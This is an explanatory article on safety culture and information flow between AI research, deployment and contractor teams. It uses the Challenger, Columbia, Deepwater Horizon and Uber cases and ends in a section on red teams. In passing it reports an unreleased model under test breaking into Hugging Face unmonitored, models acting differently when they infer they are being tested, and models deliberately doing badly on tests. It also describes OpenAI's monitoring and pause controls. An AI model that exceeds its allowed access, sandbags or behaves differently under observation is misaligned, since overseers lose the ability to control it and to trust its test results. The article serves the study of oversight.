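# Safety culture and information flow between AI research teams, deployment teams and contractors

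## The teams, the contractors and the terms

At companies that build large AI models, one group trains a model, others test it, and another turns it into a product. Outside firms do part of the testing and supply much of the human labour behind the training data. Safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how such an organisation treats danger when no rule settles the matter. Information flow is a narrower subject. It concerns whether what somebody in the organisation knows about a danger reaches a person who can act on it in time.

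Both ideas come from the study of accidents in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, where investigators often found that someone had known about the danger beforehand. The standard case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review what past disasters can teach AI developers in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They recall that some people scattered across NASA's teams and contractors knew a rubber seal could fail in the cold, and that a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching. The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew two terms from her study of the decision to launch. Structural secrecy refers to the ways a divided organisation loses sight of a risk, and normalisation of deviance refers to the ways it grows used to one.

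In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist attributed this to the company having underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the allegation.

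### Five terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has followed. Suppose somebody carelessly configures a network so that a model under test can reach the open internet. The hazard exists from that day, even if the model never connects. Safety engineers distinguish hazards from harm because months may pass between the two, during which a warning could still help prevent the harm.

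Safety culture shapes what people do when no procedure applies. An engineer who sees an odd test result may have no duty to report it, and whether she does depends on what she expects to happen if she speaks up. The psychologist James Reason divided safety culture into five parts, which *The case for change*, a paper on the wellbeing of aviation workers, lists as informed, reporting, learning, just and flexible cultures. Kroll and colleagues caution that managers cannot install a culture as they would install software. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a small loss to avoid a later catastrophe.

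Safety climate is what staff say, in a survey at one time, about how much safety counts in their unit. For example, four in five members of a launch team might agree in March that their manager would delay a release over a safety concern. That result describes the team's safety climate, but the manager may act differently in April.

A handover is the transfer of a model, a finding or a duty from one unit to another, as when testers send a product team a model with a list of its known faults. Large building projects use checklists that show each subcontractor what state the others have left the site in. According to Kroll and colleagues, software teams have no equally firm practice. Their tools save every version of the code automatically, but the reasons for a decision are recorded, at best, in ad hoc notes. A team can therefore receive a complete software product without learning of any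 doubts about it.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before public release. At OpenAI, for example, staff can let a model into the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) quotes the usual definition, which covers only systems available "exclusively for the developing organization", and rejects it because a model would drop out of the category on public release even if staff kept using it for safety-critical work. The paper instead counts any model that does privileged tasks inside the developer. This wider definition is better for tracing information, since a model keeps its access to company systems after launch. Outsiders see little of this use because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI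 Regulation* (2026) points out, most legal duties begin with external release.

### One model, from training to public use

OpenAI has published enough for a reader to follow a model from one group to the next. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Other companies divide it differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, finds shared elements but treats each company's policy as a distinct approach.

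In the first stage, researchers train the model, partly on material that data workers (usually outsourced staff) have written, labelled or rated. Security and infrastructure staff run the machines and the sealed environments in which the model executes code. Since the Hugging Face break-in, these teams have shared an alarm system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors that monitor the model as it works. The target is to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern first surfacing. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together. If those teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system announced in November, then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. Under these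 targets, almost all the delay comes from detecting and assessing the concern, which together can take an hour.

Safety evaluators run structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, and the red team deliberately attacks or misuses it to find its failures. Both work from samples, and OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. OpenAI also reports that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Evaluators therefore need evidence from the people who monitor live use to interpret their own scores.

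The findings then go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders that recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could do severe harm. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. The 2023 version of the framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises, set up a dedicated Preparedness team. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved that team in July 2026, a month before announcing that it would rewrite the framework.

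Once leadership approves, a deployment team launches the product and operations staff keep it running. After launch, reports of problems also come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists automated monitoring, escalation by employees (taking a concern to someone with authority to act), support tickets, regulators and the press as sources of these reports. It discusses contractors separately, under insider threats, as people OpenAI screens and trains. It does not specify which channel a contractor should use to raise a concern.

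External evaluators, the outside firms or public bodies that test a developer's models, can examine what their agreements allow. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such firms, which ITPro reports may examine material including source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the firms can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another.

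Companies' safety documents describe duties but not bonuses, so the rewards in the table below are inferences from each unit's job. Kroll and colleagues partly support these inferences. They argue that the structures and targets of AI organisations reward releases and growth, and that safety review has no veto. However, they rely on a comparison with past disasters and a handful of public cases, and did not survey AI firms.

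| Unit | Can observe | Earns credit for | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | How the model behaves and changes throughout training | New capability, on schedule | Its own training runs |
| Safety evaluation | Scores on chosen tests, mostly before release | Sound results by the decision date | Nothing alone; it informs a recommendation |
| Red team | Failures it provokes in the version it receives | Faults found | Usually nothing; it reports |
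| Security and infrastructure | Networks, permissions, logs, running jobs | No breaches, few interruptions | Jobs and access |
| Deployment | Product plans, customers' wishes, summaries of tests | Launches and growth | Its own launch, at a cost to itself |
| Operations | Live use, complaints, misuse | Uptime and quick repair | A live service or a user's account |
| External evaluators | Whatever the agreement opens | Credible findings, further contracts | Nothing; they may publish within agreed terms |
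| Data-work suppliers | The items their staff write or rate | Volume, speed, consistency | Only their own work |

The more expensive it is to stop work, the fewer people have the authority to do it. On-call staff can halt a research job at night, but only executives can halt a launch, and they rely on what others report to them.

### What organisations do with bad news

In 1988 the sociologist Ron Westrum drew up a typology of organisations, which he restated for hospital medicine in 2004. It sorts them by how they handle information, above all information that something is wrong. He traced these differences to leaders, who show what they care about by what they reward and punish. In his account, staff learn to serve those priorities, and information travels where it serves them too.

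In a pathological organisation, leaders care about personal power, so people hoard information or use it against rivals. A bureaucratic organisation runs on rules, positions and departmental turf, and information moves only as fast as the standard channels allow. A generative organisation focuses on the mission, and people tell whoever needs to know now, across departmental lines if necessary. Bjarnason (2021) reproduces a version of the table that software firms have taken up, in which the first type "shoots" its messengers, the second neglects them and the third trains them to bring bad news. Failure leads to a scapegoat in the first, to justice in the second and to an inquiry in the third. Bjarnason also remarks that most pathological organisations believe they are generative, or at least bureaucratic and improving. He offers no data for this, but it is a reason to be cautious about companies'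 assessments of themselves.

The evidence for the typology is thinner than its popularity suggests. Westrum wrote that there were many case studies but few systematic tests. His best support was Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital units, where the units with the most open nursing supervisors reported up to ten times as many errors as the most hierarchical. He conceded that this counts only reported errors, and that staff fix many errors without reporting them. The evidence on patient survival was mixed. A 1986 study linked cooperation in intensive care to lower mortality, but a follow-up did not confirm the link. A further limit, which matters a good deal for companies in a race, is that a generative company's good information flow helps it reach whatever goals it has, including shipping first.

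### A fault two days before launch

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to launch an email assistant on Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester finds that the model sends a customer's file to the wrong person in about one in fifty runs.

If the company is pathological, the tester's manager first asks who else knows. He has promised his vice-president a clean launch, so he calls the test badly designed and moves the tester to other work. Westrum calls this response suppression. The product ships, and the executives hear about the fault from a customer. The other testers have seen what happened, and they may not write down the next fault they find.

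In the bureaucratic version nobody behaves badly. The tester files a report in the right system under the right severity code, and an answer is due within five working days. The product team closed its list of known faults on Monday, and the model launches on Thursday with the fault filed but not fixed. The following week an engineer makes a local fix to the email product without asking whether three other products built on the same model also misdirect files. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from Google's research programme on software teams, gives Westrum's three marks of good information: it answers a question the receiver needs answered, it comes in time, and the receiver can use it. The tester's report answered a necessary question in a usable form, but it did not reach the product team in time.

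In the generative company, the tester calls the launch lead, who is outside her reporting line. By evening the evaluators have repeated the test on the exact version due to ship. Somebody checks the other products for the same fault, which makes the repair a global fix, and somebody else asks why the earlier tests missed it. The launch may still go ahead on Thursday, perhaps with file sending disabled, but the person who makes that decision will have known about the fault since Tuesday.

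Even so, she has to decide under pressure, with the launch party booked. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, in which teams agree in advance on the level of failure at which new features must wait. Leaders can usually override the limit, but the culture discourages this and requires a written review afterwards. Such a limit, say one misdirected file in ten thousand, would also have rescued the bureaucratic company, provided that exceeding it stopped the launch instead of sending the problem to the queue.

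A tester inside the product team knows whom to call, but she shares the team's deadline, its bonus and probably its assumptions about what the model would never do. A tester at an outside firm does not share that deadline, but she may be testing last month's version, and her only contact may be the person who manages the contract. High-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with few accidents, deliberately give units overlapping duties so that one can check another, though Kroll and colleagues warn that the overlap brings coordination risks of its own. A boundary between units can therefore reduce the hazard by protecting independent judgement or increase it by blocking warnings, and the question is when it does each.

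## How divisions between teams create hazard

Accident inquiries give the best evidence of how divisions between teams create hazard, because investigators can interview everyone involved and check their accounts against the paperwork. Two inquiries reconstructed, almost hour by hour, how NASA lost the shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Private companies had similar failures in the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion of 2010 and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In each case, people inside the organisation already knew something relevant to the danger.

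### What senior NASA managers did not hear

NASA bought Challenger's booster rockets from a contractor, Morton Thiokol. Each joint in a booster had two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes four levels of launch review. Contractors certified their own equipment at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed it at Level III, followed by the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Level II and the head of space flight, Jesse Moore, at Level I.

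In July 1985, erosion on a backup O-ring from an earlier flight showed that the main O-ring had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. The paperwork from the reviews for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick but didn't mention the problem.

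On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F at lift-off. They presented their concerns by teleconference that evening, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

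| Person | What he knew before launch | What he could do |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol engineer | Cold slowed the seals, and the coldest earlier flight had left the most soot | Advise his managers |
| Robert Lund, Thiokol vice-president | The engineers' whole case | Recommend for or against launch |
| Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall (Level III) | The whole argument and the six waivers | Constrain the launch or tell Level II |
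| Stanley Reinartz, Marshall (Level III) | The whole argument | Tell Aldrich |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | Some people at Thiokol had objected, and the matter was settled | Object, from outside the launch chain |
| Arnold Aldrich (Level II) | Rough seas and ice on the pad | Stop the launch |
| Jesse Moore (Level I) | Nothing about the dispute | Stop the launch |

Mulloy and Reinartz, of Marshall, telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night about the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. Mulloy had to discuss that weather because the launch rules set a limit for it, but they set none for the temperature of the joints. He told the commission that the seals were therefore a Level III matter, which Level III had resolved, and he did not mention them to Aldrich. Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" fits this call well, because Mulloy reported what the rules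 required him to report, and Aldrich, who could have stopped the launch, still did not learn that the contractor's engineers opposed it.

The commission was harsher, and found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, recounts the charge that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Some evidence supports this view too. Reinartz's deputy had advised him that evening to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had made the decision not to. Better reporting rules would have helped, but Reinartz also had discretion and used it to keep the matter at Marshall.

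The Rogers Commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Its evidence included testimony from officials that they would have objected, but they testified after seven people had died, and few people in their position would say otherwise. It is still reasonable to conclude that the warning would probably have stopped the launch if it had reached them, because even Hardy, who rejected the engineers' argument, would not overrule a contractor's "no".

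### How a fault becomes normal

Normalisation of deviance develops over time. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the flaw in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. After the accident, Aldrich found this change in the records of earlier reviews. An early review gave figures for the erosion and expressed limited concern. A review in early 1985 referred back to those figures. Later reviews noted only that erosion had happened again and was of no concern. Because the booster project did not class the erosion as an anomaly, it filed no anomaly reports, and the system for tracking problems from one flight to the next did not record it.

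The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found much the same history in 2003, this time with insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. After a piece dented a metal box on a booster in October 2002, managers classed the loss as an "action", a milder label than the "in-flight anomaly" they had previously used for foam from that part of the tank. The review for the next flight accepted that it was safe to continue, on the grounds that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights. On 16 January 2003, a large piece hit Columbia's left wing.

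Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of Columbia's flight, looked up that reasoning five days later and told her superior that it was "lousy then and still is". Both had attended the earlier review, and neither had questioned the reasoning there. Going back on it was hard because anyone who now called foam a danger to the shuttle would contradict a formal conclusion that many of the same people had reached one flight before.

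The managers had some grounds for their view. A long run of safe flights is some evidence of safety, and the engineers' data were thin. Boisjoly admitted on the teleconference that he could not quantify his concern, and someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. The problem was that before both accidents, engineers found that they had to prove the shuttle unsafe, although NASA's usual rule required proof that it was safe. Lund said that he noticed the reversal only several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not.

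### Requests and test results without an owner

No camera at the launch site had a clear view of the foam hitting Columbia, so engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. A group from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, was assigned to assess the strike. Under NASA's procedures this group should have been a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place under the programme's managers, but nobody gave it that status. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described it as in organisational limbo, with a deadline for its results but no manager responsible for its work.

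Three requests for images went up by three different routes:

- On the second day of the flight, the head of the photo-analysis group asked a launch manager, Wayne Hale.
- On the sixth, a United Space Alliance manager, whose staff on the assessment group were worried, asked Lambert Austin, another NASA manager.
- The same day the group's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his own engineering department, which lay outside the chain of command for the flight.

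Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department about images. When Ham heard about it, she asked several managers who had a "requirement" for them. None of them knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the group that was analysing the strike, and that group mistook the cancellation for a final refusal of its own request. Nobody in the flight's chain of command held the security clearance needed to know how good the images might be. The managers asked who wanted the images before asking whether there was a good reason for them. CAIB called the conduct of the programme's managers and engineers overconfident and often bureaucratic.

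Without photographs, NASA lost its best chance of finding out how serious it was while the crew were still in orbit, though photographs could not have undone the damage.

Boeing had also just moved responsibility for Crater, a program that predicted how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, from California to Houston. The transfer finished in January 2003, and Columbia's flight was the first that the Houston staff handled without the California specialists. Much of the experience needed to interpret Crater's results had stayed in California. The Houston analyst had used the program twice before and had reservations about using it for this strike. Engineers had checked it against debris of up to 3 cubic inches, whereas the foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The assessment group discounted the result because Crater usually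 overestimated damage, and it never fully explained to the managers the assumptions behind that judgement.

Contracting can create the same gap between companies. BP operated the well beneath Deepwater Horizon, Transocean owned and ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. In February 2010 Halliburton's laboratory tests suggested that the cement mixture was unstable. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that Halliburton sent BP the data from one of these tests in March, among other technical information. It found no sign that Halliburton pointed out what the data meant or that BP asked. On 20 April, after the cement was in place, BP's and Transocean's staff on the rig misread a pressure test that should have shown them that the well was not sealed. The explosion that evening killed eleven people. Transocean had had a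 similar near miss in the North Sea four months earlier but had not adequately passed the lesson on to this crew.

BP had the cement data, but the supplier could assume that BP would judge the figures, and BP could assume that the supplier would speak up if they were bad.

### Deadlines on both sides of the boundary

In 2002 NASA was working towards a launch on 19 February 2004 that would complete the core of the International Space Station. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Meeting it meant flying ten missions in less than sixteen months, so managers scheduled work over holidays and cut back or deferred some tests to save days. By December the schedule had no slack left. Members of NASA's upper management told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) that there had been no undue pressure, but staff disagreed, and the board concluded that the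 staff were right.

The board had no doubt that this pressure affected Columbia, and concluded that the date had influenced many decisions in the months before the launch. It was more cautious about the foam, writing that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strike. The best sign of this is that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next mission, which NASA's rules would have delayed if the case for flying with foam loss had failed.

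The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Jerry Mason, the executive who told Lund to change hats, disagreed. He testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and that managers were more used to such remarks than engineers were. Nobody can verify his motives, but a contractor that tests or certifies a client's product has an obvious reason to avoid a "no" that could cost it business, even if its engineers work far from the client's offices and do not share the client's deadline.

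### One fault behind several safeguards

Thiokol's managers based their final case for launching on the backup O-ring, which they expected to hold if the main seal failed. But both O-rings were rubber and cold. Boisjoly had warned that evening that if the main seal closed too slowly, the backup might not seal either, and NASA had listed the joint since 1982 as a part with no backup. After the accident, the Rogers Commission traced the loss of the shuttle to the destroyed seals in one joint of the right-hand booster. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault, here the cold, threatens both a safeguard and its backup.

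People who rely on the same source can all make the same mistake. Ham and two other managers all cited the same colleague, an expert on heat-resistant tiles, who had said that any damage would be a matter for maintenance after landing. But early analysis suggested that the foam might have hit the carbon panels on the edge of the wing, which were outside his expertise. The managers' agreement was therefore little better evidence than his opinion alone. When asked about images, NASA's highest-ranking safety official deferred to the shuttle's managers, so he added no independent check either.

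Sometimes a warning reaches managers and has no effect. On the day NASA cancelled the images, Ham asked by email whether foam was too light to ever endanger the shuttle. Austin's reply that afternoon opened with "NO" and named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. According to CAIB, the managers' level of concern did not change. This is evidence against blaming the Columbia accident on blocked messages alone.

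Several safeguards at Uber came to depend on one person. In March 2018 one of the company's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. A few months earlier the company had also cut the crew in each car from two operators to one, and the operator in this car was looking at her phone. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, so no unit was responsible for assessing the combined effect of the changes.

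The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe her as someone who takes the blame for a system she only partly controls. They add that people make poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they are not actively in control.

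A fault can also spread across organisations that buy from the same supplier. Kroll and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a faulty update to a widely used security program disrupted transport networks and financial markets. AI companies that share an outside test supplier face a similar risk.

### What a second route is worth

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. It is an illustration and assumes that each handover succeeds or fails regardless of the others. By the normal channel, a warning from Thiokol's engineers to Moore had to go through Thiokol's managers, Mulloy, Reinartz and Aldrich, which makes five handovers. If each one passes the warning on with probability 0.9, the chance that it arrives is

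0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

Now add another route of five handovers with no people in common. The warning is lost only if both routes fail, so the chance of delivery is

1 − (1 − 0.59)² ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

If the two routes share one handover, perhaps because both end with the same manager, the warning must get past that manager and also survive at least one of the two remaining chains of four:

0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.9⁴)²] ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

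Sharing a manager lowers the chance that a warning gets through by four percentage points. It also limits that chance to 90%, however many routes the company adds through the same manager. A shorter route is often better than an additional one. A single route with only two handovers delivers the warning 81% of the time, which is more often than two long routes that share a manager.

Real handovers are less independent than this calculation assumes. Aldrich listed four ways he could have learned of the O-ring problem, which were the eve-of-launch warning, a series of reviews in the summer of 1985, a budget request for parts to test new joints, and the anomaly reports. All four ran through Marshall, and none brought him a clear warning. The calculation also treats a warning as either delivered or lost, but Lucas received a version that described the matter as settled, which gave him a reason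 to stop asking.

### Do more checks make a system safer?

Researchers have argued about this since the sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. Perrow argued that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and one failure quickly sets off another, nobody can foresee every combination of small failures, so some accidents are a normal product of the design. Each added safeguard brings new parts, which can interact with the existing ones in new ways. On this view, another layer of review may make the system more dangerous while making its managers more confident.

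Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air-traffic control centres, started from the observation that some dangerous operations have few serious accidents. These organisations give units overlapping duties. According to a summary by Kroll and colleagues, they also tend to treat small irregularities and near misses as information, value maintenance as well as novelty, and spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who decides.

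Columbia partly supports both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Three separate groups asked for images, which is the kind of overlap that high-reliability researchers recommend, but the requests interfered with one another. Ham cancelled the request she knew about, and the assessment group mistook this for an answer to its own. This is the kind of problem Perrow described. However, NASA was not behaving like a high-reliability organisation. Its rules required the managers' team to meet every day, but the team met only five times in sixteen days.

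Both theories are hard to refute. If a nuclear plant runs safely for twenty years, a supporter of Perrow can attribute it to luck. If a well-regarded organisation has an accident, a high-reliability researcher can say that it had stopped meeting its own standards.

The theories are more useful for distinguishing known dangers from unforeseen ones. People at NASA had discussed both the O-rings and the foam for years, so neither accident came from a combination that nobody could have foreseen. When a danger is known, people need a direct route to someone who can stop work. That does not help with a combination nobody has imagined, because there is no warning to pass on. A simpler system or a slower pace offers more protection in that case. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions, but they also rely on Perrow's point that parts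 working correctly can combine in ways nobody foresaw.

The accidents suggest that an added check is worth its complexity only if the checker has her own evidence, reports to someone outside the project and has the power to delay the work. NASA's safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam that struck Columbia but accepted the analysis they heard, so their presence added another step but very little scrutiny.

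### Safety as a property of the whole system

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that they think technology companies have failed to learn from past disasters, and draw the parallels with AI shown in the table. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into the right classes.

| Unlearned lesson | Past case | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Three Mile Island, where knowledge about maintenance was scattered | Good test scores pass for safety |
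| Incentives favour growth and schedule | Boeing 737 MAX | Shipping comes before fixing |
| Rushing becomes permanent | Chernobyl; the submarine USS *Scorpion* | Talk of an AI race; trial versions become infrastructure |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters and guard models stand in for control of the whole |
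| Responsibility moves down to operators and users | Uber; Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" carries the liability |

The bank's own risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The department responded by changing core assumptions in the model it used to measure this risk. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

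They argue mainly that safety belongs to the whole system and cannot be judged from any one part. The system includes the model, the people who run it, their targets, the product around it and the rules for stopping. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Although its developers were worried about racial bias, they used past spending to measure how ill a patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. It could predict costs accurately and still do harm, so a team that checked only its accuracy would have missed the problem.

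A company therefore cannot buy safety as a component, which is also why the paper warns against treating culture as something to install. Its best example is the official critic. Companies like to appoint one, but experiments have found that assigned devil's advocates have limited effect when their dissent is not sincere or others regard it as a formality. According to the paper, a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Documentation has the same weakness. A form that describes a model's limits is useful if somebody must read it before making a decision, but otherwise it may just give a false sense of control.

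The paper draws its six lessons by looking backwards from disasters for their causes, which seriously limits what the lessons can show. Many companies rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without ever causing a death. Showing how much these habits raise the risk would require a comparison with similar organisations that had no accident, and the paper does not make one.

### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

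The point about reporting rules applies most directly to AI companies. A company that sets release limits for a few named dangers filters what its executives hear, much as the reporting rules did in Mulloy's call to Aldrich. If testers see a worrying behaviour that no limit covers, they may reasonably treat it as a local matter, and the executives will receive a truthful report that every limit has been met. The company can easily address this by requiring teams to report serious technical disagreement even when no limit has been crossed.

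The pressure on shuttle contractors also applies to AI contractors, because an outside tester or data supplier depends on its client for the next contract. Common-cause failure is a risk in AI too, and probably a worse one, because thousands of products may run on copies of the same model and share any fault it has, whereas each shuttle flew one mission at a time.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A shuttle launch happened at a fixed moment and nobody could reverse it. A company can release a model to a few users, watch what happens and withdraw it, so a late warning still has value. Withdrawal does not help if the model has already done damage inside the company, or if the company has published the model for anyone to copy. AI companies also see far more use of a product than NASA saw of the shuttle. Millions of conversations give them good estimates of common failures, which the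 shuttle's engineers never had, but much less information about rare and severe ones. A long period without a severe failure may make people as comfortable as 112 shuttle flights did.

The evidence also differs. NASA's engineers and managers had to explain themselves to public boards, which published their testimony and emails. For AI companies, Kroll and colleagues rely mostly on public episodes, such as the testimony of Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and teenage girls. Such cases show that the old patterns can occur in technology companies, but not how common they are in teams that build and test large models.

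Kroll and colleagues' most encouraging example is site reliability engineering, with its agreed limits on failure. But an outage loses an internet company money and damages its reputation almost at once, so its executives have their own reasons to accept a delayed launch. They have less reason to accept one when the danger falls mainly on outsiders. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment to it has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

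## Red teams: what they are given and what happens to their findings

A red team's job is to tell its own company about problems while there is still time to act on them. The work has eight steps, and the red team fully controls only the attack itself. Companies that have described their practice divide control roughly as follows.

| Step | Who usually controls it | How a finding gets lost |
|---|---|---|
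| Scope | Product managers or clients | Nobody looks for the harm |
| Access | Whoever holds the model | Testers get a version that lacks the fault |
| Time | Whoever sets the launch date | Testers stop too early |
| Attack | The red team | Testers keep to familiar ground |
| Written report | The red team, within limits set by a manager or contract | Someone softens or withholds it |
| Ranking | Product and safety staff | A severe fault gets a low rating |
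| Repair | The product team | The team fixes one case, or nothing |
| Retest | Whoever grants access again | Nobody checks the version that ships |

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China about how red teaming works in practice. The interviewees were in-house red teamers, red teamers at outsourcing firms, engineers who did the work on the side, a product manager, university researchers and an outside expert on risk. The researchers identified three patterns that weaken red teams. Resistance means the organisation refuses to make a change that a finding calls for. Inertia means the team finds little because its setting discourages hard scrutiny. "Mediocracy", their term for the third, means the organisation deals with only the worst harms.

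The sample is narrow. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, the average age was about 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Some joined the study through other interviewees, so they may share a social circle. The affiliations in the method section add up to only 15 people. The missing two are almost certainly the first two interviewees, with whom the researchers refined their questions, because the affiliations and average age are both correct if those two are excluded. This error doesn't affect the findings, but the inexperience matters more, because junior testers can report what a manager said but seldom attend the meetings where managers weigh a finding against a launch date.

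### Scope and access

One interviewee tested a social media company's comment-writing bot against a list of banned keywords. His team of four divided the list and kept their discussions to it. The risk expert, who tested a government chatbot, received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by public agencies and firms that monitor the internet. Such tests don't cover harmful answers that contain none of the listed words, so these answers can go unreported without anyone suppressing them.

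An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to punish only the worst. Ren and colleagues see this as mediocracy. By contrast, a company building a therapy program arranged for a counsellor to follow up when testers showed signs of distress.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team first asks what harm could follow from a product in use, then works back to the ways someone could cause it. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. One model might write stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, so a test scoped for the first may miss the main danger in the second.

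A red team's scope also needs updating when a product changes. OpenAI's answers in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* mention new red-team assessments when infrastructure, application code or threats change.

The company that holds the model decides which version testers receive. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers by default get models and information that the company intends for the public or considers ready for production. OpenAI grants deeper access when the question being tested requires it. For GPT-5, some outside groups tested versions both with and without safeguards. Others could read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which may reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

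A red team that tests a model with its safeguards in place may miss what the underlying model can do, while a team that tests only the bare model cannot find weaknesses in the product around it. Microsoft's red team, for example, found an outdated component in a video-processing product that could have exposed internal systems. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, so a team with access to the model alone would have missed it.

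### Time

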